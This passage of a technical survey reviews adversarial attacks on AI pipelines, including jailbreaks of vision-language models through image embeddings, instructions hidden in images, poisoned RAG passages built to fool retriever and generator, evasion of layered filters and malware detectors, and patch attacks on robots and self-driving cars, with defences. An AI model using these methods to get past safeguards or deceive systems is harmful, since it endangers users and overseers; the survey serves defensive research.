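In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) used the method to get past the safety training of two early vision-language models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. They split a forbidden request into a vague text question about a picture and an innocent-looking picture whose embedding was close to that of the forbidden subject. The language models had learned to refuse harmful text, but the harmful part of the request arrived through the encoder. The attackers needed only the publicly available encoder CLIP and 10 to 15 minutes per picture on a modest graphics processor.

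Three volunteers judged the answers. When the target picture combined an object with written words, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the lower figure to LLaMA-Adapter V2's weaker understanding of images, not to better safety.

The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when the target was the embedding of a caption instead of a picture. CLIP's training matches pictures with captions, but their embeddings still occupy separate regions. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that aiming for a caption moved the picture's embedding far from those of real pictures, so the language model could barely interpret it. Language models' unpredictable responses to unfamiliar embeddings usually help attackers, but here they seem to have hindered the attack.

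They also tested pictures that a third party planted while a user made an ordinary request, such as help with an email asking for a day off. The attacker's content appeared in the answer 81% of the time on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

Three years later, Zini and colleagues found much lower success rates for targeted attacks on newer open models. Increasing the limit on pixel changes from 0.05 to 0.20, a fifth of the full brightness range, raised the rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 9% to 25%. These lower rates don't show that newer models are safer, because the tests paired pictures at random. An attack might have to make a picture of a dog in a meadow pass for one of a bedside lamp, whereas a jailbreak only has to convey a subject.

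Attacking Qwen2.5-VL through its encoder alone produced an adversarial image in about 100 seconds, whereas an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The saving grows with the size of the language model, since the encoder makes up only 0.9% of the 72-billion-parameter version. Zini and colleagues left defences and transfer between models for later work.

### Patches that make robots fail

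A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. It usually contains the same kind of encoder as a vision-language model. An attacker can't normally change every pixel from a robot's camera, but can put a printed patch where the camera will see it. Researchers have attacked driving planners in similar ways.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed a patch using only the model's encoders. They adjusted it to move the picture's embedding away from its normal value and to disturb the match between parts of the picture and the words of the instruction. The patch covered 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 view, about 5% of it. They tested it in a simulator on four groups of tasks, and compared it with a patch of random noise.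 Averaged over the four groups, the robots failed at these rates:

| Model | No patch | Random noise | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π0 | 15% | 19% | 46% |

OpenVLA uses one camera, while the other two models also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view helps, though the models differ in other ways. The finished patches looked a little like robot arms. The researchers suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because the arm is in nearly every training picture.

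These are system-level failures, but the patch only stops the robot from finishing its task. The attacker doesn't control what the robot does instead.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) designed a patch using only the first 10 to 40 frames of a task, whereas earlier patch attacks had used a recording of the whole task. They placed the patch where the model's attention was strongest, then adjusted it to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. When the attack used 30 frames, OpenVLA failed in 81% of simulated runs, compared with about 59% under an older method given the same frames. With 10 frames, the new attack's rate fell to 59%. These rates include runs that would have failed without an attack.

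They also printed a patch 18 centimetres wide and stood it in front of a real robot arm. Over 50 trials with and without the patch, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. They didn't report a comparison with a harmless printed sheet. Random noise nearly doubled OpenVLA's failures in Xu and colleagues' simulations, so any strange object in view might have caused part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

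Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows less about the task than earlier attackers did. This attacker must know more about the model than Xu and colleagues' attacker, because the method uses the full model's attention and predicted movements. Making a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful processor, so a real attacker would probably prepare one from an earlier run of the same task.

### What the remedies leave open

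Area scaling removes the original scaling weakness by averaging all the pixels in a block. To turn a white block black, an attacker would have to visibly blacken all sixteen pixels. But area scaling doesn't stop Zhao and colleagues' attack, because their lettering still appears when the pixels are averaged. In their tests on an open model, area scaling lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%, and compression and blurring did no better.

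A check that compared the full-size picture with nine shrunken versions worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%. When the attackers had access to the check and retrained their image generator once to evade it, the check still cut their success rate from 43% to 15%. It raised no false alarms on 110 clean pictures, but it has to examine every picture ten times.

Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking pictures. Products can limit the size of uploads instead, and if they must alter a picture, they should show the user the version that the model will receive. The user and the model then see the same picture, but the model may still obey instructions that it can read at full size. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports success rates of 47% on GPT-5.5, 47% on Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro for instructions placed in images. Telling the models to treat the image as data reduced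 these to 36%, 11% and 14%. A Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea behind image-scaling attacks to other preprocessing steps, namely audio transformations and dithering.

None of this protects the encoder. Xu and colleagues hardened OpenVLA's encoder by training it to give images with an adversarial patch the embeddings that the original encoder gave the clean versions. They also trained it to keep the embeddings of clean images nearly unchanged, so the rest of the model needed no retraining. The average failure rate under their patch fell from 100% to 66%, though it was still 91% on the longest tasks. Failures without a patch rose by less than two percentage points. The hardened encoder gave less protection against an attacker with access to the whole model. An older attack that used the whole model and targeted the robot's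 movements still caused failures in 78% of runs.

Keeping the encoder private denies attackers its gradients, but Gao and colleagues' attack needed only labels, and Chameleon's needed only the model's replies. An attacker could also build the picture using a public encoder. If the private encoder is a lightly retrained copy of that one, the two may be similar enough for the picture to work on both. Zhao and colleagues' pictures, selected using an open Qwen model, succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that encoder attacks transfer, because the pictures contained legible letters, which don't depend on the quirks of one encoder.

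Developers can also limit what a deceived model can do. Trail of Bits advises that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's confirmation. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar theft, but nobody can approve every small movement of a robot arm.

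## One input built to defeat several modules at once

A confirmation step puts one more layer between a deceived model and the damage it could do. Developers often add several layers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a system has three filters and each misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

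or 0.0125%, which is one attack in 8,000. If the filters all miss the same attacks, the share is still 5%, or one in 20, and two of the filters are useless.

Real filters probably fall in between, and a little overlap lets many more attacks through. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and each filter misses half of the hard attacks and catches all the others. Each filter still misses 5% overall. Even if the misses among the hard attacks are independent, 1.25% of all attacks get past the three filters, a hundred times the first estimate. Filters trained on similar data may well miss the same attacks, because they learn the same fragile patterns.

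These figures describe attacks drawn at random from a test set, so an attacker can do better than any of them. An input that all three filters miss will keep working until someone changes a filter. At a rate of one in 8,000, even random guessing has a 50% chance of finding such an input within about 5,500 tries.

### Searching for a shared blind spot

A joint attack replaces blind guessing with a search that lowers a combined score. With three filters, the score of an input x′ is

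w₁L₁(x′) + w₂L₂(x′) + w₃L₃(x′).

Each L is large when its filter rates x′ as very likely to be an attack, and each w is a weight. The total can be low even if one filter still catches the input, because the search might fool the other two thoroughly. Attackers can deal with this by raising the weight on that filter.

Unrelated filters offer much less protection against this search than the multiplication above implies. Suppose an input gets past each filter once it has moved a distance m in that filter's direction, and the three directions are at right angles. Moving m in all three directions takes a total distance of √(m² + m² + m²), or about 1.7m. Going from one filter to three cuts the success rate of random attacks by a factor of 400, but an attacker who knows the directions needs a change only 1.7 times as large. Filters protect better if their directions conflict, and if two directions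 are exactly opposite, no input gets past both filters.

The weighted sum suits filters that examine the same input. If one module alters the input before the next receives it, the attacker can backpropagate the final module's loss through both.

### Three levels of malware detection

Antivirus products commonly check a file at several levels, but their makers keep the details secret, and academic researchers have mostly studied one detector at a time. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open system that also checks files at several levels.

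Its signature level compares each file with 236 byte patterns from known malware and with a list of known harmless programs. If nothing matches, the static model, a collection of decision trees, uses the file's contents to estimate how likely it is to be malicious. The dynamic model, a transformer, analyzes a record of what the file does in an emulator. The signature check takes hundredths of a second, while emulation takes about eight seconds.

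To save time, the system can use the static model alone to classify the clear cases. It labels a file harmless if the model's estimate is at most δ and malicious if the estimate is at least 1 − δ, and it sends only the files in between to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tested 37 configurations. Thirty-six of them combined one of twelve values of δ, from 0.01% to 3.7%, with one of three training schemes, which differed in whether the later levels were trained on all the data or only on files that the earlier levels had left undecided. The other was a standard system, in which the emulator runs every file that the earlier levels haven't identified.

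On ordinary files, early filtering reduced accuracy only slightly. The configuration that was quickest to train still caught about 96% of malware, with about 1% false alarms. The standard system needed at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as the others.

The researchers then altered 700 malicious files in ways that left their behaviour intact. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so the attacks used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates from a batch. The attacker had one of four levels of knowledge. In the standard system, the signatures stopped these shares of the attacks:

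| What the attacker has | Target of the search | Share stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither module | A stand-in static model | About 75% |
| The signatures | The signatures and a stand-in static model | About 25% |
| The static model | The real static model | About 75% |
| Both modules | The signatures and the real static model | About 25% |

Stealing the static model did not help an attacker get files past the signatures. An attacker who knew the signatures could search for files that evaded both at once, and the signatures then stopped only a third as many files. So the signatures work well as long as they stay secret, but vendors often store them on customers' computers, where an attacker can extract them.

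These figures are for individual modules, and the two models still check a file that passes the signatures. The standard system was the most robust configuration against nearly every kind of attacker.

Early filtering let attackers bypass the dynamic model. With δ at 3.7%, the system classified a file as harmless without running it if the static model's estimate was below 3.7%, so an attacker who got past the signatures had to evade only one learned module. In the configuration that filtered its training data most heavily, the dynamic model was also weak. It learned from 3,373 reports instead of 67,611 and stopped virtually none of the attacks that reached it. The filtered systems were most robust with δ at about 0.3% to 0.5%. Smaller values made them less robust, perhaps because they leave more decisions to the dynamic model, which is less accurate than the static one.

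Even the standard system may be less robust than the results suggest. Ponte and colleagues ran their searches against the early levels, or stand-ins for them, and then transferred the resulting files to the complete system. They never attacked the dynamic model directly because they found no stable public tools for doing so. An attacker who optimised against the whole system's output would do at least as well, so the measured robustness is an upper bound.

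They ruled out that stronger attack because each query could require waiting for the emulator. Their searches allowed up to 500 queries, which would take a little over an hour per file at eight seconds each. That is a long time for a study of 700 files and 37 configurations, but an attacker with one file and one target could easily wait.

The attacks also slowed the system because files that evade the early levels reach the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could overload it on purpose.

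### A purifier in front of a classifier

A diffusion purifier tries to clean a picture before a classifier sees it. Diffusion models, which are best known for generating pictures, learn to remove random noise in small steps. In the method that Lee and Kim (2023) describe in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, the purifier first adds noise on purpose, replacing the picture x with

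√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps grows. The purifier then removes the noise, and the attacker's change should disappear with it.

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds 100 of a possible 1,000 steps of noise. With the usual settings, this makes a about 0.9. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a typical size of 0.32, whereas the attacks in the main tests could change a pixel by at most 0.06. More noise would hide larger changes but also erase more of the picture.

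A purifier needs no changes to the classifier, so it is easy to add to an existing system. Only certified denoising comes with a proof. The evidence for other purifiers comes from tests, and the early tests were too easy.

To attack both modules, the attacker has to send a gradient back from the classifier through every denoising step. Ordinary software stores every step's intermediate results, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has. Researchers therefore used approximations such as BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the picture unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean picture. It works much less well for diffusion purifiers, which make larger changes even to clean pictures.

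The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which saves memory by estimating the gradient with a numerical solver, but solver errors can make the estimate inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead approximated the purifier with fewer denoising steps and computed the gradient of that shorter process directly.

Attackers can also compute the exact gradient. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, and Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, did this by storing little more than the picture at each step and recomputing everything else during the backward pass. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, this doubled the running time but kept memory use constant regardless of the number of steps.

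DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell as the gradients improved. These results are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

| Gradient through the purifier | Who measured it | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| As if the picture were unchanged (BPDA) | Li and colleagues | 81% |
| Adjoint method | DiffPure's developers | 71% |
| Shorter denoising process | Lee and Kim | 47% |
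| Exact | Li and colleagues | 46% |
| Exact, judged over 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 43% |

Differences of a few points mean little here, since Li and colleagues list 51% for Lee and Kim's method. The drop from 71% to about 45% is much too large to explain that way. DiffPure still helps, because attacks of this size reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. Lee and Kim cut the accuracy of the purifier GDMP from 76% to 24%. Du and colleagues tested a purifier built on an energy-based model, another kind of generative model, and measured 50% accuracy with BPDA but only 6% with exact gradients. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied pictures, DiffPure's developers had reported 41% with one classifier and 44% with another. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34%, though on only 100 pictures.

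How well a purifier protects a classifier also depends on the purifier's training data. When Du and colleagues used one trained on pictures of food to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 8%, compared with 35% for a similar purifier trained on CIFAR-10.

### Counting failures when the defence is random

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that the purifier can itself be attacked. The purifier is a neural network whose output depends on its input, so an attacker with accurate gradients can find input changes that make it produce a picture the classifier gets wrong. According to the paper, many researchers had instead treated the purifier as a fixed barrier that always returns a natural picture.

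Kassis and colleagues also found mistakes in earlier programs that were supposed to compute exact gradients. For example, rounding could cause the denoising network to run at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes.

The purifier's randomness makes the results harder to interpret. It adds fresh noise on every run, so the classifier may get the same adversarial picture right once and wrong the next time. If the classifier is wrong in 20% of runs, the attack will usually fail in a single-run test. An attacker who can submit the picture ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one mistake, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. A majority vote over many runs would almost never get the picture wrong.

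Careless counting can also exaggerate an attack's strength. The earlier DiffAttack paper reported that its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 47%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, judged each picture over 50 purifications, and measured an accuracy of 62%.

Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed, and by that standard robustness dropped below 17.19%. The standard suits spam and phishing, where attackers can retry freely, but it is too harsh for a system that blocks a user after one or two failures.

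Majority voting restored part of the protection, but Kassis and colleagues defeated that too, bringing accuracy close to 0%. They used smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels, which are harder for a denoiser to remove. The altered picture had to look similar to the original, but the change to each pixel could exceed the usual limit, so the result isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

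Newer purifiers have done better so far. Li and colleagues trained theirs on attacked pictures and gained an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adjusts the picture repeatedly, guided by denoised versions of it at several noise levels. One plain version kept 88% accuracy against an attack with approximate gradients, but only 71% against a different attack through the full process. A hybrid version, which adds a learned model of what adversarial changes look like, scored about 87% on both. It also scored 90% against Kassis and colleagues' smooth changes, which reduced standard purifiers to 0%.

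The hybrid's results may not hold up under larger tests or stronger attacks. The full-process test covered only 128 pictures, and the test with smooth changes covered 64. The full-process test also used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks that Lee and Kim had found less effective against random purifiers than a simpler method. DiffPure scored 64% under AutoAttack and 47% under the simpler method.

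Researchers have begun to test purifiers on the web pages that agents read. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports an attack that sends gradients through every denoising step and averages over the noise. Running the attack longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so even an attack with exact gradients can stop too early. When the attacker could change pixels by up to half the brightness range, the two purifiers still scored 30% and 35% on ten pages. An attacker with that much freedom should succeed almost every time, which suggests that the attack still missed some changes that would have worked.

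### A passage that must fool two models

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model, the generator, uses them to write an answer. An attacker who can add to the collection, for instance by editing a wiki, can plant a false passage. The chance of success is

P(retrieved) × P(false answer, given that it was retrieved),

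so the passage has to work on both models.

PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024, joined the question itself, which makes the passage look relevant, to a false text supporting the attacker's answer. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from passages of this kind and planted one per question. Without further optimisation, the false answer appeared 27% to 60% of the time, depending on the models and the questions.

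Tuning the passage on one model can make it less effective against the other. Wang and colleagues added a short string of text to each passage and optimised the string on the generator alone. On one set of questions, the passage then reached the retriever's top five results only 72% of the time, and the false answer also appeared 72% of the time. Almost every passage that reached the generator produced the false answer, so the failures came from retrieval. Joint-GCG, which optimises the string on both models, raised the retrieval rate to 99% and the false-answer rate to 92%.

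The attack builds on a method that improves a string by swapping tokens. For each position in the string and each token in the vocabulary, the gradient estimates how much a swap would help, and the program tries the promising ones. The retriever and the generator have different vocabularies and may split the same text in different places, so their gradient tables have different numbers of rows and columns.

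Wang and colleagues first used the tokens that both models share to learn a mapping between the vocabularies that expresses each retriever token as a mixture of generator tokens. They then passed the retriever's gradients down to individual letters and averaged them within each generator token. For example, the retriever might split "unlock" into "un" and "lock", with gradients of 1 and 4, while the generator splits it into "unl" and "ock". If each letter takes its retriever token's gradient, "unl" gets the average of 1, 1 and 4, which is 2, and "ock" gets 4.

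With the tables aligned, the attack follows a weighted sum:

(1 − α) × (generator's gradient) + α × (retriever's gradient).

The weight α is meant to keep the planted passage from slipping down the ranking. It depends on how far the passage's retriever score exceeds that of the best genuine passage. But the formula as printed raises α, and with it the emphasis on retrieval, as this lead grows, even though the passage then needs less help to rank highly.

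Wang and colleagues tested two retrievers, two generators and three sets of 100 questions. Joint-GCG produced the false answer 87% to 99% of the time. LIAR, an earlier attack that optimises against the retriever first and then the generator, did so 84% to 98% of the time. Joint-GCG beat LIAR by at most nine percentage points, and by less than four on average.

The alignment contributed little to the attack's success. In one test, Wang and colleagues dropped it and used only the generator's gradient, but still scored each candidate on both models. Success fell by no more than 2.3 points. An attacker who can query a retriever for its scores but can't see its weights might therefore do almost as well.

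The attack had its highest success rates when the attacker had the weights of both models and could see the genuine passages competing with the planted one. When Wang and colleagues used invented passages in place of the genuine competitors, the success rate with one pair of models fell from 94% to 62%. Passages without any optimisation succeeded 51% of the time.

Transfer attacks were weaker too. Passages tuned on one of the two open generators, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, worked on the other 41% of the time, and the gain over plain passages on GPT-4o was only two points. Retrieval transferred better, at 80% to 100%, but plain passages already reached 70% with one retriever and 98% with the other. Both open generators are also small and old by now. These results show that the attack works on a system whose parts the attacker can copy, but they are weak evidence about current commercial products.

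### Defences as further modules to fool

Wang and colleagues tried two defences against Joint-GCG. One, SmoothLLM, randomly changed 5% of the text, which tends to break a finely tuned string. On one question set, it reduced the attack's success rate from 87–96% to 41–56%. It also lowered the share of correct answers by two to five percentage points when there was no attack. Plain, unoptimised passages had succeeded 27–51% of the time on the same questions without a defence. SmoothLLM therefore removed much of what the optimisation had added, but it probably does little against a false passage written in ordinary language.

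The other defence was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. The optimised passages were unusual by this measure, so Wang and colleagues adapted the search to satisfy the filter as well, discarding any candidate it would reject. With half the usual number of search steps, the adapted attack still succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 49% for plain passages.

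Developers also put layers of filters around chatbots. STACK, a 2025 study by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, found that an attack designed for the whole set of layers could defeat safeguards that had stopped simpler attacks. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed in *The Attacker Moves Second* included separate models that screen the main model's input.

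## Attacks on the driving pipeline, from camera to steering

Each module in a self-driving car does a different job, whereas the safeguards around a chatbot mostly check the same message one after another. Detection draws a box around each object in a camera frame. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames, so that the car follows one pedestrian instead of dozens of unrelated boxes. Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. The car then moves, which changes what the camera records next. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, so the car's mistakes and corrections affect later frames.

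In the older design, developers build these modules separately and connect them with human-readable outputs, such as a list of boxes and speeds. In an end-to-end model, they train all the stages together, and the stages usually exchange hidden states. The gradient of a planning error can then reach every earlier stage, which helps both developers and white-box attackers.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that make the vehicle itself break a safety or functional requirement. It covers 21 of the 9,748 papers returned by a database search. There seem to be few system-level tests, but these figures don't measure how rare they are, because a broad search returns many irrelevant papers.

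### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Researchers have often attacked stop signs by adding a printed pattern that makes a detector miss the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether this would make a car drive past the stop line. They used five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from a road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign.

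The researchers then simulated a car and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at the rates they had measured. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. Four of the five combinations had module-level success rates between 41% and 71%. The fifth reached 5%, perhaps because the researchers had a different copy of the detector. None of the five combinations made the car cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

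The tracker explains much of this. It drops an object only after R frames in a row without a detection. If an attack hides the sign in each frame with independent probability p, the chance that it does so in R particular frames is

p^R.

One attack hid the sign in 9.6% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles per hour has to brake. At that rate, the chance of hiding it in six consecutive frames (R = 6, the value in Apollo) is less than one in a million. If the attack hid the sign in 98% of frames, the chance would be 89%.

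Hiding the sign achieves little once the car is within its stopping distance, because by then it has either started braking or can no longer stop in time. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. With firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour and 20 metres at 35.

Hiding a stop sign from the detector at long range may also have no effect. The highest module-level rate, 71%, was an average over nine distance ranges. In the farthest five, the detector never found even an ordinary stop sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack reduced detection only within 10 metres, which was too late.

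Wang and colleagues then designed patterns to attack the whole driving system. Earlier attackers had trained theirs on all apparent sign sizes equally. A sign of width L at distance D has a width of s = fL/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. As a car approaches at a steady speed, the image of a distant sign grows slowly, so most frames show a small sign. The frequency of each size is proportional to 1/s², which makes a width of 30 pixels four times as common as one of 60. Wang and colleagues trained their patterns on this distribution, and only for distances between the car's braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector could find the sign.

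With both changes, the car crossed the stop line in about 70% of runs, up from 0%. These figures are averages over six combinations of attack, detector and speed, and the individual rates with both changes ranged from 10% to 100%. One change alone gave an average of 20%, and the other alone gave 28%. The average module-level rate rose much less, from 55% to just over 73%.

One of the older attacks still caused violations in about 18% of runs at 35 miles per hour when Wang and colleagues varied the tracker settings and the strength of braking. The rate reached 50% in one setting with gentle braking, which lengthens the stopping distance to about 36 metres, and was 0% whenever the car braked firmly. Another older attack, which hid a pedestrian with a printed T-shirt, caused collisions in about 47% of runs. The simulation may have made all the attacks look weaker than they are, because it deleted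 each detection independently. In real video, missed detections probably occur in consecutive frames, which would make a tracker more likely to drop the sign.

### Making perception late

An attacker can also leave the sign visible and make the car respond to it too late. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *SlowPerception* with a projector that cost about $500. Their attacker has white-box access to the detector but needs only a rough idea of how the tracker works. The projector could sit on a nearby car or a drone.

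Matching K new detections with M tracked objects can take a number of steps proportional to K × M². Detectors usually limit K, so the attack raises M. The projector cycles through several patterns, each of which makes the detector report many phantom objects. The boxes from different patterns have different proportions, so the tracker adds them as new objects instead of matching them with one another. The tracker keeps objects in memory for a while after they vanish, and each pattern returns before its phantoms expire. Most of the phantoms don't appear in the tracker's output, which helps the attacker because a planner that received hundreds of obstacles might stop the car before it could crash.

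On recorded driving videos, the attack raised the average number of tracked objects from 26 to about 2,700 and the average delay to 8.3 seconds. With the real projector in two car-park scenes, the delay averaged 2.5 seconds and ranged from 0.8 to 5.7, depending mostly on the tracker. About 99% of the delay arose in tracking, so a speed test of the detector alone would not have revealed it. The detector's step for removing duplicate boxes, which earlier attackers had tried to slow down, took about 2 milliseconds.

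To measure the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues added a delay of about 0.9 seconds, the average for the least affected tracker, to two simulated systems. A car at 35 miles per hour travels roughly 14 metres in that time. In one scenario another vehicle merged in front of the car, and in the other the car approached a stop sign. The car collided or failed to obey the stop sign in every run in five of the six combinations of scenario and speed, and in 80% of runs in the sixth, an average of 97%. The only failures from two older delay attacks were in one combination, at a rate of 20%.

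The 97% system-level rate applies to a delay of that length, not to the projector. The delays came from car parks, where vehicles were turning or parking. The simulated cars drove at 25 to 35 miles per hour. A projected pattern might also be much less effective on a sunny road.

Patterns made for one detector delayed systems with another detector by a total of only about 0.03 seconds or less. Patterns optimised against three detectors at once caused delays of between 3 and 7 seconds. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses could therefore try optimising patterns against several likely ones.

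### When the other sensors still work

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Sensor fusion combines camera and lidar data, and developers may hope that the lidar data will correct errors caused by an attack on the camera. An attack may still succeed by fooling only the camera, though an attacker could also look for one object that fools both sensors, using the same kind of combined score as an attack on several filters.

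Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked only the cameras of two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser. They ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, on one 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. The attacker could neither see the models' weights nor query the models. The three attacks simulated blur from sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that add ghost objects.

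The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each mistake, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. Constant blur cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. When the blur affected only one frame in eleven, about twice a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70.

The other results were erratic. With interference on every fourth frame, Transfuser kept its perfect score when the interference was strong but scored only 13 when it was weak. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. With a single route, a few chance encounters in traffic can decide the score, so only the largest drops are informative. Those drops show that a working lidar doesn't always compensate for failed cameras.

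Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its driving commands, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with limiting the damage. The controller also made the car slow and hesitant. Even without an attack, the car ran out of time after 74% of the route. The two models differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't show how much the controller contributed.

The researchers also trained a small detector to compare overlapping camera views and successive frames. It identified all three attacks with 100% accuracy, but they had trained it on those same attacks and didn't test it against an adaptive attacker.

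### Noise between jointly trained modules

An attacker with enough access could skip the camera and alter the data passed between modules. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe an earlier attack that adds noise at these interfaces, so that errors accumulate on the way to the planner. They argue that this attack is impractical on a real road because it requires complete knowledge of the model. Their own attack changes only the camera image and needs gradients only from the model's transformer backbone.

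Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, tested three kinds of interface noise on the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD. UniAD has stages for tracking, mapping, predicting motion and occupied space, and planning. The first attack used the noise at each stage to disrupt the nearest task, the second used all the noise to increase the model's combined error, and the third used all of it to disrupt the final plan.

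The third did the most damage and the first did by far the least. The researchers measured error as the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds. Their figures imply that the plan-targeted noise raised UniAD's error from 1.1 metres to about 6 metres, while a standard attack on the picture alone raised it to 2.4 metres.

Someone who can write to a car's hidden states could probably also change its steering commands directly, so these attacks are more useful as stress tests than as predictions of what real attackers would do. Their results suggest that the errors that most harm a module's own task differ from those that most harm the plan.

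### Picking an unsafe path

Many recent planners choose from a list of candidate paths. A learned module called a scoring head scores each candidate, and the car follows the highest-scoring path. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes DERAIL, an attack that makes an unsafe candidate score highest.

Picking the highest-scoring path gives no useful gradient, because a small change to the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged. The attackers therefore calculate gradients from an average of all the candidate paths, weighted towards those with higher scores. They alter the front-camera picture to push this average path forwards regardless of traffic, sideways off the road, or into sudden changes of speed. They then test the altered picture on the real planner, which still picks the single highest-scoring path.

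Suppose the safe path leads an unsafe one by a margin m, and each score changes by at most L per unit of change in the features that the scoring head receives. If the features change by Δ, the unsafe path can win only if

2LΔ > m.

Because L is an upper limit, the formula proves only that the safe path keeps its lead when Δ is too small to meet this condition. It does not prove that a larger Δ causes a switch, although Bouzidi and colleagues present the condition as sufficient for one. A developer who knew m, L and the largest possible Δ could use the formula as a guarantee, and formal verification of perception and control uses bounds in a similar way. The experiments provide the evidence that the margins are small enough to attack.

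The researchers tested four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, with full access to the weights. No pixel changed by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%. They also simulated a patch on a nearby vehicle, with one patch for all the usable scenes in a driving log. The planners' paths led to collisions at these rates:

| Planner | No attack | Altered picture | No attack, patch scenes | Patch |
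|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1% | 38% | 1% | 14% |
| GTRS-DP | 11% | 51% | 9% | 11% |
| GTRS-Aug | 10% | 45% | 3% | 9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 8% | 26% | 1% | 3% |

The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but in its results 60.4% is the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road, and the highest collision rate is 50.7%.

The paper also reports a 100% attack success rate on all four planners, but it counts any drop in the planning score as a success, even without a crash. Patches of random texture met this standard 42% to 55% of the time while leaving the collision rates almost unchanged, so the collision rates are much better evidence of danger.

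On DiffusionDrive, attacking only the encoder by pushing image features away from their normal values left the collision rate at 1%, compared with 38% under DERAIL. Patches designed using only the encoders made robot arms fail far more often, but any disruption can stop an arm from finishing its task. To cause a crash, the attacker has to move the features in a direction that makes the driving system select a dangerous path.

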